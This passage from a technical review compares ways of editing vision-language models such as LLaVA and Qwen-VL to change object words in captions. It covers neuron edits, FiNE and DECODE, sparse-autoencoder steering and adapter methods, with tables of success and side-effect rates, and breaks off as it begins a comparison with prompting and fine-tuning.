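| River with a waterfall | a river flowing through a rocky area… | unchanged | unchanged |

This is encouraging, because the edit was made without using the second bird. The formula shows how an edit can carry over to a picture on which the neurons are less active. Suppose the toy neuron, edited at an activation of 2, has an activation of 1 on a new picture. It now contributes 0.15 to "cat" and 0.35 to "monkey", where the unedited neuron would have contributed 0.4 and 0.1. The edit shifts the gap between the two words by 0.5 instead of 1. The effect weakens as the activation falls, and at some point the model will return to the old word.

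Two edits and one new bird barely test whether the method generalizes. Both photographs also show a bird standing by water, so it is hard to tell how well the edit would work on photographs of an eagle in flight or a roast chicken.

The river picture is an easy test of locality. It contains no bird, so the neurons chosen for "bird" are probably almost inactive on it, and an edit that acts through them can hardly affect the caption. A picture of an aeroplane or a squirrel would have been a harder test. Even though the caption didn't change, the edit could have raised the score of "horse" considerably without making it the top choice.

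### One word piece at a time

The algorithm uses one unembedding row for the source and one for the target. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it can only replace one word piece with another, and many words consist of several pieces.

When the source word is split into several pieces, an edit can easily change the wrong word. LLaVA's top neuron for "toy" is the one that promotes "to", so an edit from "toy" to "gun" would probably lower the score of "to" and raise the score of "gun" each time that neuron is active. This could affect the preposition in a sentence like "A man is walking to a shop." Replacing the first piece also doesn't delete the others. If "green" in "greenhouse" became "barn", the model might still write "house" next.

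With a long target, the edit can favour only the first piece, and the model has to finish the word. The appendix shows how this can go wrong even with short targets. An edit from "trees" to "cloud" produced "cloudy", and the targets "sun" and "hall" became "sunny" and "hallway". In each case, the model probably wrote the piece that the edit favoured and then added a further ending. The "ship shipment" fits the same pattern, since the edit favoured "ship" twice and the model added "ment" the second time.

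This limit doesn't affect examples such as replacing "dog" with "mouse", but it matters for the proposed applications. The preprint suggests that targeted editing could help with anonymization, compliance and brand alignment. All of these involve names, and names of people and companies often take several word pieces.

### Counting successes

Few later studies measured how often such edits work, and those that did measured something slightly different. Sato and Takagi's suppression scores measure only removal, because noise does not steer the model towards a new word. Fang and colleagues, who edited generated pictures, used the internal state for the new object as a definite target, which Pan's loss lacks, but they did not report a success rate.

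*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reporting a success rate for this kind of edit. Its method, DECODE, ranks neurons by Pan's attribution score and adds a learned change to each chosen neuron's output vector. It differs from Pan and colleagues' method mainly in its loss. DECODE runs the whole model and raises the probability of the intended answer, so the loss reflects attention, later layers and the rest of the network. It can also handle answers of several word pieces, but it needs gradients through the model, which Pan and colleagues had set out to avoid.

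Fu and colleagues edited facts about people and things, using MMKE, an existing benchmark. They asked each question both with a picture and as text alone, let the model answer freely, and counted how often its response exactly matched the new answer.

| Assistant | Reliability with picture | Reliability, text only | Generality with picture | Generality, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 91.7% | 96.3% | 91.1% | 83.6% |
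| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.1% | 94.5% | 88.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 97.6% | 92.7% | 93.8% | 84.9% |

Changing the output vectors of selected neurons can therefore produce the intended answer more than nine times out of ten, at least when the changes are trained on the model's real output. FiNE, a later editing method also led by Pan, reached 97.0% with LLaVA on questions with pictures. These rates can't be applied to Pan's original algorithm, because it doesn't use the real output. They are also for factual answers, which are usually all the question asks for, rather than for replacing one noun in the middle of a caption.

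DECODE edits two sets of neurons, one chosen with pictures and one with text alone, because the two sets can be almost completely different. In InstructBLIP, the top 50 neurons for a question that relied on a picture and the top 50 for a text-only question about the same fact had an overlap score of 0.018. In Qwen-VL, the score was about 0.3.

An edit to the neurons that respond to pictures may not fully carry over to text. When Fu and colleagues edited only the picture neurons in LLaVA, the model gave the new answer to 88.5% of questions with pictures but only 63.9% of questions in text. After they edited the text neurons as well, both figures were above 93%. Pan's algorithm takes all five neurons from a single run on a photograph and has no second stage for text. A model that now calls the cat in the tree a monkey might therefore still use "cat" normally in a conversation without pictures.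 That would suit someone correcting one caption but not someone trying to remove the word from the assistant altogether.

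## What else changes when a neuron is edited?

A targeted edit permanently changes the model's weights, so it can affect inputs unrelated to the original photograph. Some of these side effects follow from the arithmetic of the edit. Others depend on when the neuron is active and how later layers use its output, and only experiments can reveal those.

### Which words, pictures and conversations?

Suppose someone has added Δ to a neuron's output vector, and the neuron has an activation of *b* on a new input. The direct score of any word then changes by:

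change in score = *b* × (*u* · Δ)

Here *u* is the word's row of the unembedding. In an edit from "cat" to "monkey" with the squared penalty, Δ points from the row for "cat" towards the row for "monkey". A word's score rises if its row points the same way as Δ and falls if its row points the other way.

For the toy neuron, Δ was (−0.25, 0.25). The table gives the changes for "cat", "monkey" and three other words with made-up rows, first on the photograph used for the edit and then on an input where the neuron is a quarter as active.

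| Word | Row | Change at activation 2 | Change at activation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | −0.50 | −0.13 |
| kitten | (0.8, 0.1) | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| bridge | (0.3, 0.3) | 0 | 0 |
| ape | (0.1, 0.8) | +0.35 | +0.09 |
| monkey | (0, 1) | +0.50 | +0.13 |

The edit also unintentionally lowers the score of "kitten", by 70% as much as that of "cat". The penalty in the loss doesn't prevent this, because it limits the length of Δ and not its effect on any particular word. The scores of plurals and translations would change too if their rows resemble those of the two edited words. LLaVA's language model also allows negative activations, and when the neuron's activation is negative, the edit would favour "cat" over "monkey".

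The pictures affected depend on which neuron is edited. An edit to unit 2461, the LLaVA neuron that ranks high for both "dog" and "cat", could also change the captions of dog pictures. An edit to unit 212, the punctuation neuron, could add "monkey" to captions about churches and fences.

If the neuron is also active when the model writes a story about a cat with no picture as input, the edit makes the word "monkey" more likely in the story too. If the neuron responds only to pictures, the story should stay the same.

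Researchers have done little testing of what else changes when a neuron is edited. Pan and colleagues checked their edited model on one other bird and one river, but did not measure related words, similar animals or text-only conversations. The best evidence on text comes from DECODE, where LLaVA gave the new answer to most text questions even after an edit to only its picture neurons. That would be a large side effect for someone who only wants to correct one caption.

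### FiNE in text-only models

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, measured side effects much more thoroughly, though only in text-only models. Their method, FiNE, changes facts that a model states, such as the host city of the next Olympic Games:

1. For each word piece of the old answer, it picks the neurons with the highest direct scores, leaving out the last few layers.
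2. It learns a change to each neuron's output vector by running the whole model and raising the probability of the new answer.
3. During this training, one penalty keeps the model's predictions within the prompt close to the original, and another discourages it from repeating the new answer.

The main comparisons are with ROME, which rewrites the second feed-forward matrix of one layer, and MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B on a set of invented facts:

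| Measure | ROME | MEMIT | FiNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that produce the new answer | 98.7% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| Other facts about the same subject kept | 49.1% | 45.0% | 92.6% |
| Other valid answers to the same question kept | 40.5% | 40.1% | 65.0% |
| Fluency (583.3 before editing) | 577.3 | 561.9 | 542.3 |
| Weights changed | 45 million | 230 million | 97,000 |

FiNE's 97,000 weights correspond to about 24 output vectors. In one example, ROME and FiNE were each used to make a model say that the actress Jean Smart is a cello teacher. The model edited with ROME then gave a Czech town as her birthplace, while the one edited with FiNE still answered Seattle.

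This locality test suits FiNE well, however. ROME's edits depend heavily on the subject's name, and most of the test's prompts are other questions about the same subject. FiNE picks neurons by the old answer, so its side effects should appear with other subjects that share that answer. For example, to change an Indian actress's citizenship, it selected a LLaMA-2 neuron that promotes "India", "Indian" and "Raj". The test should therefore check whether the model now gets other Indians' citizenship wrong, but only 0.9% of the dataset's locality prompts are about a different subject. For captions, the equivalent check would be to have the model describe a photograph of another cat.

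FiNE also has the lowest fluency of the three. Fluency falls when text becomes repetitive, and it depends strongly on which layers are edited. When Pan and colleagues allowed edits in the last layers of LLaMA-2, fluency fell to 407.9, and locality, the share of other facts kept, fell from 92.6% to 75.5%. Before those last layers, locality was better when the edits were made in later layers, rising from 80.2% with all edits in layer 5 to 95.4% with all edits in layer 25.

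The same may be true of captions. The original caption edits exclude no layers, and most of the edited neurons are in the upper layers. Captions such as "a white bag bag bag" contain the kind of repetition that FiNE's second penalty discourages. Keeping the last layers fixed would be easy to try, though it would exclude some of the neurons that contribute most directly to the word.

### One neuron, several tasks

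An edit that looks harmless in captions could worsen an assistant's performance on other tasks. Wang and colleagues developed HONES partly for this reason. They collected 12,000 COCO photographs with human annotations for four tasks: answering questions, reading text in pictures, writing captions and matching captions to pictures. They then used attention heads to find the top 1% of neurons for each task in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

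Many of these neurons served more than one task. Masking shared neurons generally did more damage than masking neurons specific to one task, and those shared with question answering mattered most. A neuron that is important for captions is therefore risky to edit, because it may well be important for something else.

HONES also includes a gentler intervention than a targeted edit. It leaves the weights alone and multiplies each chosen neuron's activation by a learned factor, with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to the original. The gains are modest but consistent:

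| Task and measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, accuracy | 65.2% to 67.3% | 67.5% to 69.1% |
| Reading text, similarity to the correct text | 0.576 to 0.602 | 0.658 to 0.679 |
| Captions, BLEU-4 | 0.129 to 0.141 | 0.224 to 0.234 |
| Finding the caption, ranking quality | 0.933 to 0.963 | 0.946 to 0.958 |

Learning factors for random neurons instead changed no score by more than 0.003. On other datasets, the original factors still slightly raised the average score, from 0.510 to 0.515 in LLaVA and from 0.570 to 0.573 in Qwen.

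Scaling can't replace "cat" with "monkey", but it also can't make a neuron promote a new word. Each set of factors was trained for one task, and these gains were measured on that same task, so they don't show whether the captioning factors make the model worse at reading text.

### Does finding a neuron tell you where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the best place to change a fact is not necessarily where the model stores it. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J knew and located each one by causal tracing, the technique behind ROME and MEMIT. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's name so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original internal states in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

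Hase and colleagues then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects.

ROME's average score was at least 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in these tests. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override what the model has gathered in several other layers. They tested fairly small models on short factual prompts, and they located layers rather than neurons.

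Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. They picked 16 of a language model's 1,024 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness and trained the best possible edit there. This edit made the model's answers about as truthful and informative as training the whole model did. Edits to 16 random heads were often just as good. When they edited single heads, 5 of the 24 they chose at random also did as well. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the location was special.

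Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) respond to Hase in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, where they argue that some ways of locating a fact are more useful than others. They edited athletes' sports in three text-only models and compared several choices of components. Editing worked best at the layers that look up a fact, where the model adds the sport to its representation of the athlete's name. Only these edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions about the athletes. These edits were also harder to undo. After retraining on half of the original facts, models edited at these layers recovered about 20% of the other half, compared with up to 63% for models edited at the locations identified by causal tracing.

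Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker results to editing components with a large direct effect on the logits, because those components turn knowledge into words but don't supply it. This is a problem for the caption edits, since Pan's score selects neurons for that same direct effect. An edited assistant might write "monkey" in its caption and still answer "yes" when asked whether the animal is a cat.

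Work on "knowledge neurons", another proposed location for facts, suggests the same thing. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method for finding these neurons to grammar. In the language model BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". They argue that such neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge, and that ROME mostly alters associations between words. If a "cat" neuron also carries grammatical information, editing it could disrupt the words around the noun.

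Hase's result doesn't transfer directly to neurons chosen by direct contribution. Causal tracing locates information about the subject, which may be many layers before the answer. The direct score measures what a neuron adds to the old word at the position where the edit has to work, so it matches the edit much more closely.

Even so, Pan's edit could succeed without the right neurons, because its formula doesn't depend on what the neurons promote. FiNE's control experiment also suggests that choosing the right neurons matters less for whether an edit succeeds than for whether it generalizes. Edits to random neurons succeeded 98.9% of the time in LLaMA-2 and 100% in LLaMA-3, though only 85.6% in GPT-J. Random neurons did clearly worse when the question used another name for the subject, scoring 73.9% in LLaMA-2 compared with 89.8% for the neurons FiNE selected.

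The direct score is poorly suited to finding neurons that generalise because it comes from a single picture and doesn't show when else the neuron is active. A better procedure would also compare the neuron's activation on many pictures with and without cats.

### Many edits in one model

Removing a list of unwanted words would take many edits, and edits can interfere with each other. If two edits modify the same neuron, their changes add up. After edits from "cat" to "monkey" and from "dog" to "mouse", unit 2461 could make both "monkey" and "mouse" more likely in the description of a picture of a cat or a dog.

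Studies of repeated editing in assistants use other methods, but they show how quickly such problems can appear. In *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed ten caption edits in the assistant BLIP2-OPT, using MEND, which trains a small network to turn each correction into a weight change. The early edits changed different weights, but later ones repeatedly changed the same small set, mostly in the same direction. The model gradually lost earlier edits. Pan's method could easily have the same problem, because neurons like unit 212 rank high for many unrelated words.

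Some methods perform worse within ten edits. In *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026), the multimodal editor UniKE lost about six or seven points on each of four measures as the number of caption edits rose from five to ten, but only three or four points on edits to visual questions. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, LDKE, fell to almost zero on most measures after ten edits, probably because LDKE's editing network was trained on the original model and no longer suits the changed one. Pan's algorithm has no such network, so it should avoid that particular failure.

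Longer tests show a similar decline:

- *ReasonEdit* (2026) followed more than 5,000 edits to visual questions. Fine-tuning, MEND and BalancEdit, which all change weights, lost accuracy as the edits accumulated, while methods that store and retrieve corrections held up better.
- In a medical assistant, *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) found that results generally worsened from 1 to 50, 100 and 200 edits. The methods failed in different ways, some by losing the edits and others by damaging unrelated answers.
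- Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, taught assistants to recognise things like regional dishes and musical instruments. Single edits worked, but performance fell rapidly when edits followed one another.

LiveEdit, from *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), avoids the problem by storing each edit in a separate small module and using that module only for relevant inputs. Its locality stayed near 100% as edits accumulated.

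Another option is to calculate all the edits together. In text-only models, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that MEMIT and a later method, AlphaEdit, failed after 2,000 edits made one at a time, while batch editing still worked after 10,000. Batch editing would suit captions well because the list of words to replace is usually known in advance. The calculation could then search for changes that satisfy both the "cat" edit and the "dog" edit.

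Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that repeated edits also made the weights in the edited matrix grow disproportionately, which gave that layer too much influence. By limiting this growth and stopping each edit earlier, they made 10,000 sequential edits without harming the model's performance on other tasks. Pan's penalty limits each change separately, so it wouldn't stop a neuron's output vector from growing over many edits.

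The closest evidence for neuron edits comes from FiNE, which still worked with 800 edited facts in GPT-J, though less well than with one. ROME already worked poorly with 100.

### Measuring damage to captions

The most direct test would be to have the model caption a few thousand untouched photographs before and after an edit, and count its mistakes about objects. COCO would be useful here because it already lists many of the objects in its pictures. The count should separate objects the model invents from objects it no longer mentions, because an edit from "cat" to "monkey" could cause both. The test should also measure how often the word "monkey" appears in captions of pictures without a monkey.

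Random photographs alone would make the test too easy, as Pan's river picture did. Nikandrou and colleagues chose unrelated visual questions that were similar to the edited example. For an edit involving cats, similar pictures would include foxes, dogs and toy cats, as well as other cats if the aim was to correct only one photograph.

A caption can stay the same even when the model's scores for words change, so researchers should also record the gap between the logits of "cat" and "monkey", and the probabilities of other words. They should always compare the edited model with the original. Li and colleagues define locality by comparing the model with its state one edit earlier, so a hundred small shifts could add up to a large one while every locality score stays high.

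Finally, an edited assistant may rely less on the picture. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) found that after edits with MEND, image tokens contributed much less to the answer, which depended mostly on the text of the question. One way to check for this is to show the assistant an unrelated picture and ask the question used for the edit. If it says "monkey" when shown a bus, the edit has tied the word to the question instead of to the cat.

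## Is a single neuron the right thing to edit?

LLaVA's unit 2461 ranks high for both "dog" and "cat", and neurons like it are hard to edit for one object alone. Several research groups have therefore edited directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector that can involve every entry of the model's internal state, and researchers can add or subtract it without changing any neuron.

### Shared neurons and spread-out concepts

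A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons and that these patterns overlap.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 1 for a cat, and 1 and 2 for a dog. Both neurons are active for both animals, so editing either neuron affects how the model processes both. But doubling the first activation and subtracting the second gives 3 for the cat and 0 for the dog, so this combination is nonzero only for the cat.

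This would explain why Schwettmann and colleagues had to silence at least 100 neurons to remove one noun, and why many of the neurons that HONES found served several tasks.

Single neurons can still matter a lot. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the text-only model Llama 3.1 8B on unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". They kept a small set of neurons working, held all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of it.

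Another test used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

In the same experiment, 257 neurons had high attribution scores for the Dallas question. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin", but some fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as a neuron for words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group mainly concerns Houston. A neuron can evidently help produce an answer without representing it, so an edit that works on one question may well affect others.

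### Subtracting a word from the picture

The simplest alternative is to take a word's direction out of the image tokens. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, call their version ProjectAway. They run the object's name through the language model and take the state at its last word piece in a chosen layer, which gives a vector *t*. Because this state also reflects the earlier pieces, the method can handle names like "hot dog". Then, while the model processes the picture, they change every image token *k* that points at least partly along *t*:

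new *k* = *k* − α × (*k* · *t*) / |*t*|² × *t*

With a strength α of 1, this removes exactly the part of the token that points along *t*. If *t* is (1, 0), a token of (2, 1) becomes (0, 1). But the setting that worked best for LLaVA was 3.5, which would reverse that part and make it 2.5 times as large, turning the same token into (−5, 1).

Jiang and colleagues tried this on 5,000 COCO photographs, targeting the objects that the model's captions mentioned. The table shows the share of targeted objects that disappeared from the caption.

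| Objects removed | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, one at a time | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Hallucinated, all together | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Really in the picture, one at a time | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Really in the picture, all together | 15.0% | 8.3% |

This edit works well for removing a hallucinated cat but poorly for removing a real one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hallucinated objects are only weakly present in the image tokens. With a real cat, the tokens presumably still encode fur, ears and a tail after the edit, and later layers can recover the cat from these features. Raising α removes more, but at high values the captions lost all their objects and became nonsensical.

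The edited captions are also less accurate than the removal rates suggest. When the edits targeted LLaVA's hallucinated objects, the hallucinated share of all objects mentioned fell from 14.6% to 11.2%. If 72.8% of the hallucinated objects had disappeared and nothing had replaced them, that share would have fallen to about 4%. The edited captions therefore probably contain new hallucinations, much as GPT-J named a lion and a zebra after an edit removed the dog from its caption.

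### Replacing one concept with another

Feucht and colleagues both remove a concept and add a new one. They get their directions from attention heads that read printed text, a task known as optical character recognition (OCR):

1. They print random English words on photographs and ask the model to transcribe them. They score each attention head by how strongly its output promotes the printed word, and keep the top 10%, which is 115 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Replacing the outputs of these heads with averages destroys the model's ability to read the words.
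2. They add up the matrices with which these heads transform whatever they attend to. The result is a single matrix *L* that turns an image token into a vector the unembedding can read as words. It works for objects as well as text. When the researchers forced the heads to attend to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers".
3. To find the direction for a concept, they go backwards. They take the concept's row of the unembedding, *u*, and multiply it by an approximate inverse of *L*, which gives *v* = *L*⁺*u*.

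The inverse has to be approximate because *L* hardly responds to some directions, which an exact inverse would magnify enormously. Feucht and colleagues keep only enough of the strongest dimensions to account for 60% of the matrix's total squared strength. When they kept all the dimensions, the edit had no effect.

At every image token and in every layer of the language model, they then change the state *a* as follows:

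λ = (*a* · *v*ₒₗₐ) / |*v*ₒₗₐ|²

new *a* = *a* − λ*v*ₒₗₐ + αλ*v*ₙₑᵥᵥ

Here *v*ₒₗₐ is the direction for the old concept, *v*ₙₑᵥᵥ is the direction for the new one, and λ measures how much of the old concept the token contains. If "ant" is (1, 0), "iPod" is (0, 1) and α is 4, a token on the ant in state (2, 1) has a λ of 2 and becomes (0, 9). A background token in state (0.05, 1) has a λ of 0.05 and becomes (0, 1.2). The edit therefore does almost nothing where there is no ant, so it doesn't require finding neurons that are active only for ants.

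The main test used 256 random ImageNet photographs. Each edit replaced the object in the picture with another ImageNet class chosen at random, and OpenAI's o4-mini rated the new caption from 0 to 10 on four questions:

- **How prominent is the added concept?** It became more prominent, but generally only with α above 1.
- **How prominent is the removed concept?** It became less prominent. The judge had instructions to give nonsense a 0, however, so a ruined caption would count as a perfect removal.
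- **How specific was the edit?** Apart from the two concepts, the captions stayed fairly close to the originals. In an earlier trial on 100 pictures, an α of 10 damaged them.
- **How coherent is the writing?** The edits did little harm to it.

Feucht and colleagues plot the average scores without giving the values, and they don't report what share of edits succeeded. This makes their result hard to compare with the removal rates above or with any success rate for neuron edits.

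Some of their examples show how much of the old object can remain. After an edit from "hare" to "cucumber", Qwen3-VL-8B described a "Snowshoe cucumber", apparently keeping half the name of the snowshoe hare. After an edit from "pineapple" to "washer", it described a washing-machine part on a decorated plate. A washer can also be a small metal ring, and a single row of the unembedding represents both meanings. Like Pan's targeted edit, the method only works for words that are a single word piece.

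### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders, which Arad and colleagues studied in a text-only model, are an attempt to undo superposition. They rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set:

*v* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*n*₁ + *f*₂*n*₂ + … 

Each *n* is a feature's fixed direction, each *f* is that feature's activation on the current input, and *b* is a constant vector. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding *v* accurately with few active features. Ideally, "cat" and "dog" become separate features even if they share all their neurons.

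Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors from LLaVA-1.5-7B's image encoder. To steer LLaVA, they set one feature to a chosen value at every image token, rebuilt the vectors and passed them to the rest of the model. A negative value suppresses the feature's concept. Given a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils as the value fell, then stopped mentioning them, though it still described the board and the strawberries. Given another photograph, it called a laptop a computer monitor, then stopped mentioning it.

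Those are two pictures, with no removal rate reported. In a larger test, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA for one word about a picture and used CLIP to compare that word with the images that most activate the steered feature. On ImageNet photographs, steering raised the average similarity from 0.211 to 0.263. Random pairs of pictures and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283, so the gain was about half of that range. The result comes from only ten features, although a test of 1,000 features on a blank white picture showed a similar gain.

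Steering this way has a side effect before anyone changes a feature, because the rebuilt vector isn't quite the original. In pilot experiments for *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), replacing the model's state with the autoencoder's version lowered accuracy by 2–5%. The remedy is to keep the original vector and add only the difference that steering makes. For one feature, that means:

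new *v* = *v* + (chosen value − *f*) × *n*

This left the baseline accuracy exactly as it was.

### Are the features better than neurons?

Pach and colleagues scored units by how similar the pictures that activate them are to each other, with a maximum score of 1. The best of CLIP's original units scored 0.01, and the best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The comparison isn't decisive, because the original units were entries of CLIP's residual stream, which mix the outputs of many layers, rather than feed-forward neurons.

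Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units in Llama when they used the activations inside the feed-forward layer instead of the entries of its output. A likely reason is that the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes meanings more likely to line up with single neurons. When they also used a better attribution method, the sets of neurons were as small as the sets of autoencoder features. Nobody has shown that this holds for object words in captions, but the result weakens the argument that neurons are hopeless units.

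*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides the one direct comparison of steering with neurons and with features, though in CLIP alone and not in a full assistant. The team sampled a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the autoencoder's features at one layer and checked which of 5,000 concepts they could steer CLIP towards. The neurons reached about 50 concepts and the features about 550. But the autoencoder has far more features than the layer has neurons, and a quarter of them comes to about 12,000. Features therefore offer more concepts to choose from, but a randomly chosen feature is no more likely to work than a randomly chosen neuron, since 10–15% of each could steer CLIP at all.

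Choosing a good feature is also difficult. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored each of 65,536 features in LLaVA's image encoder on how clearly it matched a concept and how well it steered the model towards that concept. Only 18.84% were above average on both. We'd expect about 17% if the two scores were unrelated, so knowing that a feature has a clear meaning barely helps predict whether it will steer the model. Arad and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in text-only models.

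The autoencoder may have no feature for the wanted concept. In two concept lists related to ImageNet, 27% and 45% of the concepts had no matching feature, even though the autoencoder was trained on ImageNet. Each feature got only one label, so some of the missing concepts may have a feature labelled with a near-synonym. Kulkarni and colleagues deleted the worst features and trained new ones for named concepts, which raised the average steering score in LLaVA from 0.198 to 0.261. Most of that gain seems to come from the deletion, since the old features they kept averaged 0.263 and the new ones 0.231. In one example, the new feature for "canine" made LLaVA answer "computer".

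Later work has tried to make features easier to label and to apply them more selectively. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) activate a single feature on an empty image and ask the assistant what it sees, to label the feature by its effect. *NeuronEye* (2026) groups features into concepts, picks the groups that suit the user's question and activates them only in the relevant parts of the picture. Neither paper tests swapping nouns in captions. *Dr. No* (2026) instead uses features to control whether the model answers a question at all.

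### Training an adapter to make the edit

VisEdit uses attribution to decide where in the model to edit, but it doesn't select individual neurons. In *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first measured how much each layer's outputs contributed to the answer and found that deeper layers contributed most. They then added noise to one image token at a time and measured how much the next attention output changed. In the deep layers, the most influential tokens covered the objects the question was about.

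They therefore inserted an adapter, a small trained network, just before the layers that contribute most. To make an edit, they run the model once on the picture, the question and the new answer, and store the resulting states. On later pictures, the adapter changes each image token:

new token = old token + intensity × correction

The correction is a vector that the adapter computes from the stored example. The intensity ranges from 0 to 1, depending on how relevant the token is to the edited question. In one example, Chen and colleagues changed the answer for a picture of a skateboarder to "football", and the model still correctly named the rice in an unrelated picture.

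The closest thing to a comparison with neuron edits is Transformer-Patcher, which corrects a mistake by training one extra neuron and adding it to the model. These are the results for caption edits in LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Measure | VisEdit | Transformer-Patcher |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 95.3% | 59.1% |
| Generality, new wording | 94.6% | 57.0% |
| Generality, new picture | 93.6% | 55.5% |
| Locality, text only | 100% | 64.8% |
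| Locality, other pictures | 96.2% | 89.3% |

VisEdit does much better, but the table provides little evidence about editing neurons found by attribution. Transformer-Patcher adds a new neuron and leaves the existing "cat" neurons unchanged. VisEdit's adapter had also been trained on example edits, with a loss for each of the qualities in the table. It automatically gets a perfect score on text, because without a picture there are no image tokens to change.

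The choice of layer helped less than one might expect. On visual questions in BLIP2-OPT, the average over the five measures was 97.5% at layer 19, which attribution selected, and 93.6% at layer 0. Only a very late layer did badly, with 88.0% at layer 30. Controlling the intensity mattered more for side effects. When Chen and colleagues fixed it at 1 in LLaVA, locality on other pictures fell from 94.1% to 83.8%.

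### Changing the picture or changing the word

These methods and neuron edits all add a vector to the model's internal state. They differ mainly in where they add it and what determines how much they add.

| Method | What sets the size of the change | Permanent change to the model's weights? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted neuron edit | The neuron's activation | Yes | None, only a short calculation per edit |
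| Subtracting a word direction | How far the image token points along the word | No | None |
| Replacing a concept with OCR directions | How much of the old concept the image token contains | No | None, but someone has to find the heads |
| Autoencoder steering | A value the user chooses | No | One autoencoder, reusable for many concepts |
| VisEdit | A learned estimate of relevance | No | One adapter, reusable for later edits |

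Pan's edit mainly changes the word and leaves the image tokens alone. The other four methods change the visual information before the model writes anything, so every word can reflect the change. They are better suited to making the whole description fit the new object.

Even so, changing the image tokens may not replace everything the model represents about an object. Most real objects remained after Jiang's subtraction, and Feucht's cucumber was still a snowshoe cucumber. VisEdit's training rewards the right answer, so the adapter could be inserting something close to the word "football" into the image tokens. Chen and colleagues argue that the adapter replaces the visual representation of the skateboard, because the same part of the picture influences the model before and after the edit. But that would be true in either case. Asking the edited model whether the person is standing on a board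 would be more informative.

A permanent edit is convenient for a company that wants to keep a particular word out of the output of a model it distributes, because users don't have to run anything extra. The temporary methods are easier to undo and to limit to certain requests, but anyone who has the original weights can run the model without these methods. They also have no effect on conversations without pictures, which protects ordinary text about cats but makes them unsuitable for removing an offensive word from everything an assistant writes.

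None of the four main papers on these alternatives uses Pan's targeted edit as a baseline. Feucht's comparison with plain rows of the unembedding comes closest, but it tested those rows only on image tokens. Those rows may work much better in the late layers where most of Pan's neurons are, so it's unclear which method would more reliably change the white cat to a monkey in the description.

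## How do neuron edits compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

Prompting or fine-tuning LLaVA to call the white cat a monkey is easier than editing its neurons. Prompting means adding an instruction to the input, and fine-tuning means training the model further on a few examples of the new answer. Neuron editing is worth the extra effort only if it does something these methods can't, such as permanently changing one word without affecting other answers.

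Fu and colleagues made the closest comparison, testing DECODE against fine-tuning, prompting, an external memory and another neuron-editing method. However, they edited facts about the things pictured, not the captions.

### Renaming a bird

One of the facts is the scientific name of the wryneck, a bird called *Jynx torquilla*. The edit should make the model answer *Chlorophanes spiza*, which is a different bird. Fu and colleagues asked each question in two ways, once with a photograph and a phrase like "the bird in the photo", and once in text that names the wryneck. They compared five methods:

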